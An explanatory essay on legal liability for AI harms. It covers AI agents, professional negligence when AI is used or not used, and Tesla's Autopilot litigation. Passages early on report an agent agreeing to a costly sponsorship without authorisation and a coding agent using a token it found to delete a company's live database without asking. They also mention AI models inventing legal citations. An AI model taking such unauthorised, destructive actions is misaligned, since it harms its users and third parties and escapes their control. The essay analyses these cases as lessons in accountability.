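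Yao discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, but eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means, not a frolic, because it was a way of getting him to Davos. The developer or deployer might be liable if the system could agree to payments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. The man would share the blame if he had knowingly given it general authority to spend his money.

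Lior argues the opposite, that AI agents "have no frolics to engage in", because their whole purpose is to carry out the tasks people give them. Lior's account of why the defence exists is more convincing. An employee on a frolic is pursuing her own ends, so it is fair that she alone should pay. An AI agent that drifts from its task has no ends of its own, and its drifting is one of the risks of using it.

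Yao may still be right that the developer should often pay, because the developer can build in spending limits and requests for confirmation. According to Pinsent Masons, the UK taskforce also thinks that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. But that is no reason to release the user from liability automatically whenever an agent drifts. A user who gave the agent access to her bank account and ignored it for a month made any drift far more dangerous.

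### Task, access or system?

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. The cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data.

Railway described the incident, without naming the customer, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token, a stored credential that works like a password, on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account, more than the work required. Railway's website allowed users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted data immediately.

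Nothing in this account suggests that the original task was unsuitable for a coding agent. The agent showed poor judgement by treating deletion as a reasonable step and not asking first. On Yao's test, the deletion would probably be an unauthorised means, since the agent was still trying to fix the problem. PocketOS's founder blamed both the agent and Railway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

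The agent's broad access seems to have been the most important fault. With a narrower token, the agent could have made the same mistake without reaching the database. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to the live system. But on Railway's account the agent found the token by itself, so the mistake was more likely letting it work on a machine where it could find one. Railway shares responsibility for the token because, as it admits, its own design made the broadest access the easiest to choose. It also offered no way to undo the deletion through that interface, and has since added the 48-hour delay there too.

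The rental companies that lost service did not choose the agent or decide what it could access. They would probably have to rely on their contracts with PocketOS. Even if the new EU directive had already applied, it would not have covered their lost data, because they used the data professionally.

### When one agent passes work to another

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, asks whether a user's agent may itself delegate some of its work to other agents, human or AI. American agency law generally allows a human agent to appoint a subagent only if the principal has authorised it, and makes the agent responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

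Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which liability follows the chain of contracts. Suppose an insurer buys a claims agent from one supplier, and that agent sends medical records to a second supplier's agent for summarising. The second agent leaves out crucial details, and correcting the resulting errors costs the insurer £50,000. The insurer claims the money from the first supplier, which cannot avoid paying by blaming its subcontractor, and the first supplier claims it from the second. Since the agents cannot be liable, the contracts have to bind the companies behind them.

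How much of the loss each company can pass down the chain depends on its contract with the next. If the second supplier has capped its liability at £10,000, the first supplier must bear the other £40,000. If the first supplier is bankrupt, the insurer may recover little or nothing, because it has no contract with the second. Someone outside the chain, such as a patient whose records the second agent leaks, may have no contract with any of these companies and would need to claim in tort or under data protection law.

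Tomašev and colleagues also worry that nobody will be accountable in a long chain of delegation, since a user cannot reasonably audit an agent several steps away. They propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. The first option helps only if a solvent company is answerable for the agent, and the second only if the user learns enough about the next agent to decide sensibly. They also want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

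Such a record may still lead to an agent with no identifiable owner. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that the law has governed nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to rivers, through human officeholders for two thousand years. The law can find, question, prosecute and replace those people, but some AI agents have no such identifiable human. A company that lets its own agent hire one of these AI agents gives up any prospect of recovering its losses, and would struggle to show that it delegated carefully.

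## How are professionals judged for using AI, or for not using it?

When a doctor or lawyer hands part of her work to an AI system, a court deciding whether she was negligent compares her with other competent members of her profession. English courts use the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which a doctor has taken enough care if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. Bolam was severely injured when a hospital gave him electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or manual restraint. The hospital was not negligent, because competent doctors disagreed about whether to take these precautions. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that the medical opinion must have a logical basis.

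While some radiologists use a new AI tool and others don't, each group can probably find responsible colleagues who support its choice. The Bolam test then protects both groups, until one practice becomes standard or the reasons for the other stop making sense.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied this professional standard to AI in its non-binding legal statement. *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) lists the same failings that Whittaker identifies. The table applies them to a solicitor who uses AI to review a client's contracts.

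| Failing | Example | What was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate use | She lets the AI decide whether the client should settle a dispute. | The choice to delegate |
| An unsuitable model | She uses a model that cannot read the scanned appendices. | The choice to delegate |
| Poor due diligence | She never asks how the tool has performed for other firms. | The choice to delegate |
| Failure to test | She doesn't try the tool on contracts she has already reviewed. | The choice to delegate |
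| Failure to validate output | She sends the client a summary without comparing it with the contracts. | The checking |

According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks due diligence matters most when a system is "new, innovative, or from an untested provider". Professionals must also be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how the AI works. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that a doctor who does not understand her tool will find it hard to show that she used it with reasonable care.

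### Lawyers and invented cases

Most of these failings concern the choice to delegate, but the best-known court decisions are about checking the AI's output. They arose because AI models sometimes invent legal cases with plausible names and references.

The American Bar Association, the main organisation of US lawyers, gave guidance on generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand a tool's abilities and limits and protect their clients' confidential information. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer might compare an AI's summaries of a sample of contracts with the originals. If the summaries are accurate, she may not need to read every remaining contract. But the sample has to include some difficult contracts, because accurate summaries of routine ones are little evidence that the tool can handle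 harder ones.

Under the opinion, a lawyer also may not let an AI advise a client or negotiate a claim on its own, because those tasks require the lawyer's own judgement.

England's High Court considered two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In the first, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute with a council. She denied using AI, but the court thought she had either used it or included false citations deliberately. In the second, a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself using AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators.

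The court did not condemn the use of AI, which Dame Victoria Sharp called "a tool that carries with it risks as well as opportunities", as Hill Dickinson's *Professional negligence* reports. Its main complaint was that the lawyers had not checked the citations against authoritative sources. But it also said that freely available tools such as ChatGPT could not do reliable legal research, which is a criticism of the choice of tool. On that view, a lawyer could ask a chatbot to suggest cases to look up, but could not leave the research to it. AI models have improved a great deal since the judgment, so this remark about their abilities may soon be out of date, though the duty to check will probably last longer.

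The High Court took a similar approach in *Cork v Smith* (2026), treating the lack of verification, rather than the use of AI, as the problem. The Law Gazette reports that AI-assisted material reached the court without being adequately checked, and that the law firm apologised and reported itself to its regulator.

Courts can focus on whether the lawyer checked the AI's output in such cases because checking is so easy. She can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists, so a court can hold her at fault without deciding whether she should have used AI at all. According to the Law Gazette article, future negligence claims are likely to involve subtler errors, such as a summary that leaves out an important qualification. A lawyer may have to read the whole document to catch that, which removes much of the benefit of delegating. If reading it all is impractical, a court has more reason to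 ask whether she should have delegated the task.

Better tools can also weaken the incentive to check. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert who decides whether to use AI and then whether to verify its output. In this economic model, more accurate technology can do harm because the expert stops checking when checks are still worthwhile.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose an undetected error costs the client £50,000 but costs the lawyer only £5,000 in liability and lost reputation. A check costs her £100 and catches every error. If 5% of the AI's outputs contain an error, checking saves her an average of £250 each time, so she does it. If the error rate falls to 1%, checking saves her only £50, so she stops. The client, who lost nothing to errors while she was checking, now loses an average of £500 each time and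 is worse off even though the tool is more accurate.

Rules for lawyers are still developing. *Lawyers using AI* (Pratt, 2026) discusses a consultation by the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body for England and Wales, on using AI to prepare court documents.

### When a doctor and an AI disagree

A doctor often cannot check an AI system's advice the way one can check a citation by looking it up. The outcome depends on whether the advice is right and whether she follows it.

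| | The doctor follows the advice | The doctor overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI was right** | The patient gets the right treatment. | The patient suffers harm and asks why the doctor ignored the AI. |
| **The AI was wrong** | The patient suffers harm and asks why the doctor trusted the AI. | The patient gets the right treatment. |

Courts normally see only cases in which the patient suffers harm, which can make overriding an AI look less reasonable than it is. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, gives accuracy figures for mammograms that illustrate the problem. If an AI with the same accuracy screened 1,000 women, ten of whom had breast cancer, it would flag nine of those ten and about 89 of the 990 healthy women. A radiologist who dismissed a flag would therefore be right about ten times out of eleven, but the women who sued her for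 missing a cancer would be among the nine whose flags were correct.

A doctor who follows wrong advice from an AI tool has a reasonable defence if a body that issues health service guidance, such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), has recommended the tool. Berz thinks the doctor could still be negligent if she used it on a type of patient it was not meant for, or if other test results contradicted its advice.

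Several experiments have examined how potential jurors might judge these doctors. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 US adults, each of whom read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times larger, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. The treatment always harmed the patient, so the AI was wrong whenever the doctor accepted its advice and right whenever the doctor rejected it.

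Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The averages below are for the 1,356 people who remained after the researchers excluded others, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended this dose | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Five times larger | 5.09 | 3.87 |

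The rating was 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by 0.68 points, so the AI's recommendation affected the rating more than standard practice did.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) and found the same pattern. They present this as a successful replication, but the AI's support added only 0.42 points, about a third as much as in the earlier study. The two studies worded the question a little differently, so the drop may not mean that people had become less impressed by AI.

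They also surveyed Germans, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves. The 248 German doctors were more lenient than the Americans. They gave a doctor who accepted the AI's advice an average score of about 6, whichever dose the AI recommended, and a doctor who rejected the advice between 5.3 and 5.8. Among 1,358 members of the German public, the AI's support added only about 0.2 points on average.

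Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people for verdicts on two stories about radiologists who had missed something on a scan, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one story, the radiologist missed a bleed in a stroke patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

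Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologists. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third if they were told how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic until they hear about its errors. That would explain why participants sympathised with a radiologist who contradicted the AI, but it less obviously explains why they sympathised with one who agreed with it.

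People may also judge a radiologist by whether they read the scan before seeing the AI's result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a later experiment with 282 people, in which an AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal but the radiologist saw no bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, already knowing about the flag, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. That fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Although this radiologist missed the bleed twice, participants may have given them credit for forming an independent opinion and then reconsidering it.

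None of these studies reproduced a full trial, with competing experts and jurors who discuss the case, and in England a judge would decide the case rather than a jury. The studies are therefore more useful for comparing situations than for predicting how often patients would win.

### Can it be negligent not to use AI?

The classic American case on failing to adopt new technology is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928, two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed forecasts that would have led them to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that this was no defence. He reasoned that an entire industry may have been too slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

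American courts have traditionally given more weight to custom when judging doctors. But some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would do, as Tobia and colleagues note. This standard gives courts more room to follow Hand. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple test for glaucoma, even though the profession did not routinely test people under 40.

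In England, a court could reach a similar result under *Bolitho* if doctors had no logical reason for avoiding a tool. The taskforce concluded that professionals can be negligent for failing to use AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists its three examples:

- A radiologist does not use an extremely effective system for identifying tumours, although it was available at a reasonable cost.
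- An auditor does not use AI to look for fraud in a business with so many transactions that people could not review each one.
- A solicitor does not advise a client to consider using an AI tool to review a large volume of documents.

The case for expecting a professional to use AI is probably strongest for the auditor, because without it most transactions go unexamined. The solicitor only has to raise the possibility with the client. The radiologist's case is harder, since a person can read a scan without AI and the hospital probably decides which software to buy. If she asked for the tool and the hospital refused, the hospital is more likely to be at fault.

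The comparison with radios also has limits. A radio was cheap, and hearing a forecast did not make a captain worse at steering, whereas a medical AI tool can introduce new errors and takes a lot of work to install. Berz reports that the National Health Service has identified 29 compliance steps for using AI, 20 of them legally required.

Berz argues that a doctor is not negligent merely because she does not defer to a machine that performs better on average. The machine may be better than the average doctor but worse than this one, or may do badly on patients like hers. Berz cites research in which AI models for hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Always following whichever performs better on average could also harm minorities who are poorly represented in the training data.

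On this view, a doctor has a duty to use a tool only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its purpose, data and limitations. She has a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if she can also understand, in clinical terms, why the tool made it. Even then, she may depart from it for a good reason.

The argument about averages is not enough by itself. Doctors prescribe drugs based on average results, and a doctor who believes she is better than a machine rarely has figures to prove it. Berz's point about the quality of the evidence is stronger, because approval of an AI tool currently offers much less assurance than approval of a drug. The requirement that doctors understand each recommendation is more doubtful. If a good trial showed that following an opaque tool saved the lives of patients like her own, a doctor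 would have little reason to ignore its advice just because she couldn't explain it.

Berz and the taskforce disagree less than they may seem to, since a radiologist can use an AI tool and still overrule it. They differ more on when a duty to use AI begins. Berz would generally wait for official endorsement, though established professional custom could eventually suffice instead. Legal Futures reports that the taskforce would have courts consider professional guidance, "if any", alongside expert evidence. A duty could therefore arise earlier under the taskforce's approach.

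A patient who complains that her doctor did not use AI must also prove that using it would probably have prevented the harm. Clyde & Co warn that it may be difficult to recreate the AI's output. An expert might be able to run a stored scan through the tool, but only if the version available at the time still exists.

### Pressure from both sides

Professionals may therefore be criticized both for relying on AI and for not using it, as Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* points out. A radiologist could answer both criticisms by using a suitable tool and thinking carefully about its advice, but she may not have time. If her hospital introduces a tool that flags 98 scans in every thousand, most of them wrongly, and gives her no extra time to examine them, she must either accept the flags or dismiss them hurriedly. The hospital has then delegated badly, and it would be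 unfair to blame her alone for her mistakes.

Records can help a court tell a considered decision from a careless one. Clyde & Co advise doctors who use chatbots to write down why they chose the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Hughes-Williams and Brain report that Vos, who chairs the taskforce, tells lawyers to keep an audit trail showing that they checked the output.

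A doctor should also record why she did not use a tool or follow its advice. Berz would accept as a reason that the tool was unavailable, that the patient was unlike those it was designed for, or that the patient refused it, but not only that the doctor felt uneasy. A radiologist who overrides a flag might note that the suspicious patch also appears on a scan from three years ago and has not grown. Other experts can assess that reason, and the date on the note shows that she did not invent it after the patient sued.

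Missing records damage a defendant's case most when the defendant had a duty to keep them. Berz contrasts two English-language precedents. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had not taken compulsory noise measurements, so the court treated the claimant's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the judge drew no inference in the claimant's favour from a missing call log, because nobody was required to keep one.

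Records can also count against the professional, for example if a log shows that she looked at a flagged scan for only four seconds. But if a hospital records how often the AI tool's flags are wrong, she can use the figures to explain why she overrode a flag. The hospital can use the same figures to decide whether to keep the tool.

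## Who answers when a driving system is used outside its operating limits?

Companies that build driving systems are expected to state in advance the conditions in which each system can drive. These can include the type of road, the weather, the speed, the time of day and the traffic. SAE International, the engineering body whose standard J3016 supplies most of the industry's vocabulary, calls these conditions the operational design domain (ODD).

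When Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, for example, the system's operational design domain (ODD) covered mapped motorways in daylight and heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h. The car left this domain, even on the same motorway, as soon as the traffic cleared and the driver wanted to go faster.

Someone who uses a driving system outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for, makes the same kind of mistake as an insurer that uses a dental-claims system on hospital claims. But the developer of a driving system can often make this mistake impossible, so the developer may be to blame as well as the driver.

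### Who is driving

J3016 has six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At the two lowest levels the human does most or all of the work.

| Level | Who is driving while the system is on | What happens at the edge of the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The human, who must watch the road while the system steers and controls the speed | The human has to notice and take over |
| 3 | The system | The system asks the human to take over |
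| 4 | The system | If nobody takes over, the system brings the car to a safe stop |
| 5 | The system | There is no edge, because the system can drive wherever a person could |

A Level 2 driver has delegated the steering but not the driving. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, despite its name.

UN Regulation No. 157, which has governed automated lane keeping on motorways since 2021, requires the system to be able to stop the car safely if the driver ignores a request to take over. J3016 does not require this of every Level 3 system. Under the regulation, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car must slow to a stop with its hazard lights on. At 130 km/h, the regulation's top speed since 2023, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, so the system has to detect conditions well ahead. If the car is approaching the end of the motorway, the system must issue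 the request early enough to stop before getting there. A sudden downpour is harder to handle, because the system may have to keep driving outside its ODD until the driver takes over or the car has stopped.

Level 2 systems have no comparable handover, since in theory the driver never stopped driving. Some simply switch themselves off when they can't cope.

### A line in the manual or a lock on the switch

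A company can state the system's operating limits in a manual and trust drivers to obey them. Or it can use gating, which means building the system to prevent drivers from switching it on or keeping it on outside those limits.

Regulation No. 157 requires gating, so drivers can activate the system only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, and only when conditions such as the weather allow it. UN guidelines of 2024 recommended that automated driving systems in general prevent activation unless the conditions of their ODD are met. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving that builds on those guidelines. These rules do not cover Autopilot, because they concern systems at Level 3 and above, which do the driving themselves. The United States also does not apply Regulation No.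 157.

American carmakers have made their own choices about how to limit the use of Level 2 systems. From 2017, General Motors sold Super Cruise, which worked only on divided highways that the company had mapped and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Tesla relied mainly on its manual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the manual for the 2019 Model S described Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". A limited-access road has ramps for entering and leaving, and no junctions to cross. But drivers could still activate Autosteer on two-lane country roads.

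Gating has drawbacks. Maps go out of date, and a driver may lose useful help on a road the system would have handled well. A system that cut out abruptly at a boundary could also cause a crash, so it needs a way to hand back control. But a manual depends on every driver reading it, remembering it and choosing to comply, even on a tedious commute.

### What the crash investigators found

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigated the Tempe crash, began raising this problem with Tesla years before the company lost a trial over it.

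In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. Autopilot had steered for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The highway had junctions where traffic could cross, and Tesla had not designed Autopilot to detect a truck crossing the car's path. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting Brown disengage from driving for so long and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against.

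In 2017 the board recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, add safeguards to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked for better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla was the only one of the six that did not reply.

In March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, entered the paved area beside an exit and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Its driver, Walter Huang, died. The NTSB found that Autopilot had steered the car there because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not reacted because he was relying on Autopilot and was probably playing a game on his phone. It also criticised Tesla's driver monitoring as ineffective.

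A geofence, which restricts where a system can be used, would not have saved Huang, because he was on the kind of road for which Tesla intended Autopilot. Better monitoring of his attention might have saved him. If a reasonably attentive driver uses the system on a road full of hazards it cannot detect, a geofence might prevent a crash that better monitoring would not. This is why the board wanted both safeguards.

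Tesla told the NTSB that operational design domain limits did not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. That accurately describes the driver's role under J3016, but it is a weak reason to let drivers use the systems on roads that Tesla considers unsuitable.

The NTSB can only recommend changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that oversees recalls, did not adopt the NTSB's advice on restricting use, and Tesla relies on that in its defence. But according to the court order, NHTSA later investigated Autopilot and described a "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority". Tesla responded with a recall in December 2023 that did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads. NHTSA then opened a new investigation into whether the recall was adequate, noting 20 crashes since the recall.

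### The crash at Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* tested Tesla's approach in court. George McGee had owned his Model S for three months and regularly drove it about 100 miles between Boca Raton and his home near Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019 he was using Autopilot on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road where people often walk and park.

The car limited its cruise control to 45 mph on a road of that kind, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while Autopilot continued to steer. The car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. About a minute later he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash, with only a visual alert.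 The car ran through a T-junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

The 45 mph limit is awkward for Tesla because the company had evidently built the car to distinguish highways from lesser roads. It used that ability to restrict the car's speed on lesser roads, but not to prevent drivers from switching Autopilot on there.

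Tesla could also have known that McGee was an unreliable supervisor. The car monitored his attention by measuring the force of his hands on the steering wheel, and warned him when it detected none. Three warnings led to a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted the car into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again, which took him two and a half minutes on average. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash and was one warning away from another.

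The car recorded all this, but Tesla gave McGee no further training and did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. His record resembles the warning signs in a negligent entrustment case, with Autopilot as the dangerous thing and McGee as the person unfit to use it. The victims' side relied on strict product liability instead.

### When is the design defective?

According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the victims' side mainly argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could activate it outside its operational design domain (ODD), and that it did too little to keep drivers attentive. They also argued that the car should have braked or sounded an alarm when it detected the obstacles.

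Florida courts use two tests for a defective design, and the court set out both.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Drivers had been using Autopilot on such roads for years, so Tesla could not win merely by showing that McGee had ignored the manual. It is less clear what an ordinary consumer expected. McGee testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle, but he also accepted that watching for stop signs was his job. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. The ordinary driver therefore probably knew that it couldn't, but a company that sells a great many cars has to expect that a large number of drivers will think it can.

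Under the risk-utility test, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The victims' side cited Super Cruise as proof that a carmaker could confine a system to suitable roads. To keep drivers attentive, their expert Alan Moore proposed suspending Autopilot for a week after a strikeout. Tesla had since adopted a week-long suspension itself, so it was hard for the company to argue that one would be useless.

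Tesla replied that SAE guidance left the choice of road to a Level 2 driver, and that the law does not require a foolproof product. Tesla is right about the law, and under either test a company may sell a car that reckless people can crash. But Tesla had already identified the roads where Autopilot was unlikely to work properly, so the alternative design only required it to enforce its own limit.

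In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find the design defective. She also let the jury consider whether the warnings were inadequate, partly because they might have been hard to find in a manual on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed two other claims, one because nothing suggested that this car differed from Tesla's intended design, and the other because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said about it.

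### Would a different design have prevented the crash?

It is harder to show that the design caused the crash. Moore accepted that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that McGee might have reached for his phone anyway. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

Florida law requires that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury, but it need not be the only cause. Bloom thought it reasonable to infer that without Autopilot, McGee would have had to keep his hands on the wheel more or risk leaving his lane. That seems right, because although people do reach for dropped phones in ordinary cars, they are less likely to keep looking down for long if nothing else is steering.

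Tesla also objected that nobody could know whether a one-week suspension would have been in force that day, because a stricter rule would have changed how McGee drove beforehand. Bloom called this argument persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh. She reasoned that McGee would either have driven more carefully to keep Autopilot or gone on misusing it and probably lost it. Moore's evidence that suspensions change behaviour was thin, since it came partly from undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. But McGee hurried to reset the system after each strikeout, which suggests that he would have disliked losing it for a week.

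### The verdict

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) reports that it valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's bill was:

- Total compensatory damages: $59 million + $70 million = $129 million
- Tesla's share: 33% × $129 million = $42.57 million
- Punitive damages, against Tesla alone: $200 million
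- Total for Tesla: $242.57 million

McGee had already settled with the victims' side separately. Tesla could have settled too, for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025), but it refused.

It mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were Tesla drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% to blame would have recovered nothing, so Tesla could have owed McGee no compensation for the same defective design if he had been the one injured. Bystanders have a much better claim because they had no part in the decision to use Autopilot.

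Florida law allowed punitive damages only if, beyond the defect, Tesla had shown a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom had let the jury consider this mainly because the NTSB had warned Tesla and there was evidence that the company could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads but chose not to. The victims' side also relied on Tesla chief executive Elon Musk's grand claims about Autopilot, although Hanson Bridgett reports that Bloom rebuked them for taking some of Musk's statements out of context.

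In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She said the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Stempel of Reuters.

### The appeal

Tesla has appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Stempel reports that Tesla argues McGee deserved all the blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support the company. Several business groups also support it.

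*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes the fullest argument for Tesla's side on liability. The Chamber says that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that geofencing, camera-based monitoring and braking for hazards outside the car's lane were not customary. It points out that under a Florida statute, courts must judge a design by the state of the art when the company made the product.

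This argument is more convincing about braking than about geofencing. Automatic braking for objects off to the side would have made some cars brake for no reason, risking rear-end collisions. But Super Cruise had already shown that a carmaker could keep a Level 2 system off roads like Card Sound Road. The statute refers to scientific and technical knowledge, and a precaution can be well within that knowledge before it becomes customary, as radios were in *The T.J. Hooper*.

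The Chamber also argues that the verdict punishes innovation, since nobody would have said that a Tesla sold without driver assistance needed a geofence. That is true, but a car without driver assistance would not have kept steering while McGee searched the floor. A company that adds a feature deserves credit for the crashes it prevents and is also responsible for the new risks it creates. The Chamber's worry would be more serious if courts held companies liable for every imaginable misuse. In this case, regulators and investigators had described the misuse, and Tesla's cars had recorded it.

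The victims' side argues that manufacturers must guard against carelessness they can foresee. In its view, McGee's conduct would relieve Tesla of liability only if it was "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre", and looking away because the car seems to be driving itself is none of these.

Tesla has a better case on punitive damages. In *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeal court rejected them in a suit over a similar fatal crash at Delray Beach in March 2019. It reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and complied with industry standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. Federal judges applying Florida law generally have to follow such decisions unless they have good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, adds that punishment makes little sense when a third party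 bears most of the fault and the company has taken steps to reduce the risk.

However, the court in *Banner* was deciding before trial whether the plaintiff could seek punitive damages, whereas the jury in *Benavides* had heard all the evidence. The NTSB had concluded that Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable conditions contributed to the Delray Beach crash. Complying with industry standards is weaker evidence of good faith when a safety agency has told a company that its safeguards are inadequate.

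Even if the appeal court allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Florida generally limits them to three times compensatory damages. Bloom applied the limit to the full $129 million, which would permit up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters say the limit should apply only to Tesla's share. The Chamber gives the example of a company that is 1% responsible for a $1 million loss. Under Bloom's approach, the company could owe $3 million in punitive damages on top of $10,000 in compensation, a ratio of 300 to 1. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the US Constitution permits a ratio of no more than 1 to 1 here.

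| If the appeal court decides that ... | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| The whole verdict stands | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Florida's limit applies to Tesla's share | up to $127.71 million | up to $170.28 million |
| The Constitution allows only one to one | up to $42.57 million | up to $85.14 million |
| Tesla is liable but should not be punished | none | $42.57 million |
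| Tesla is not liable | none | none |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August 2026, and there has been no reported ruling since.

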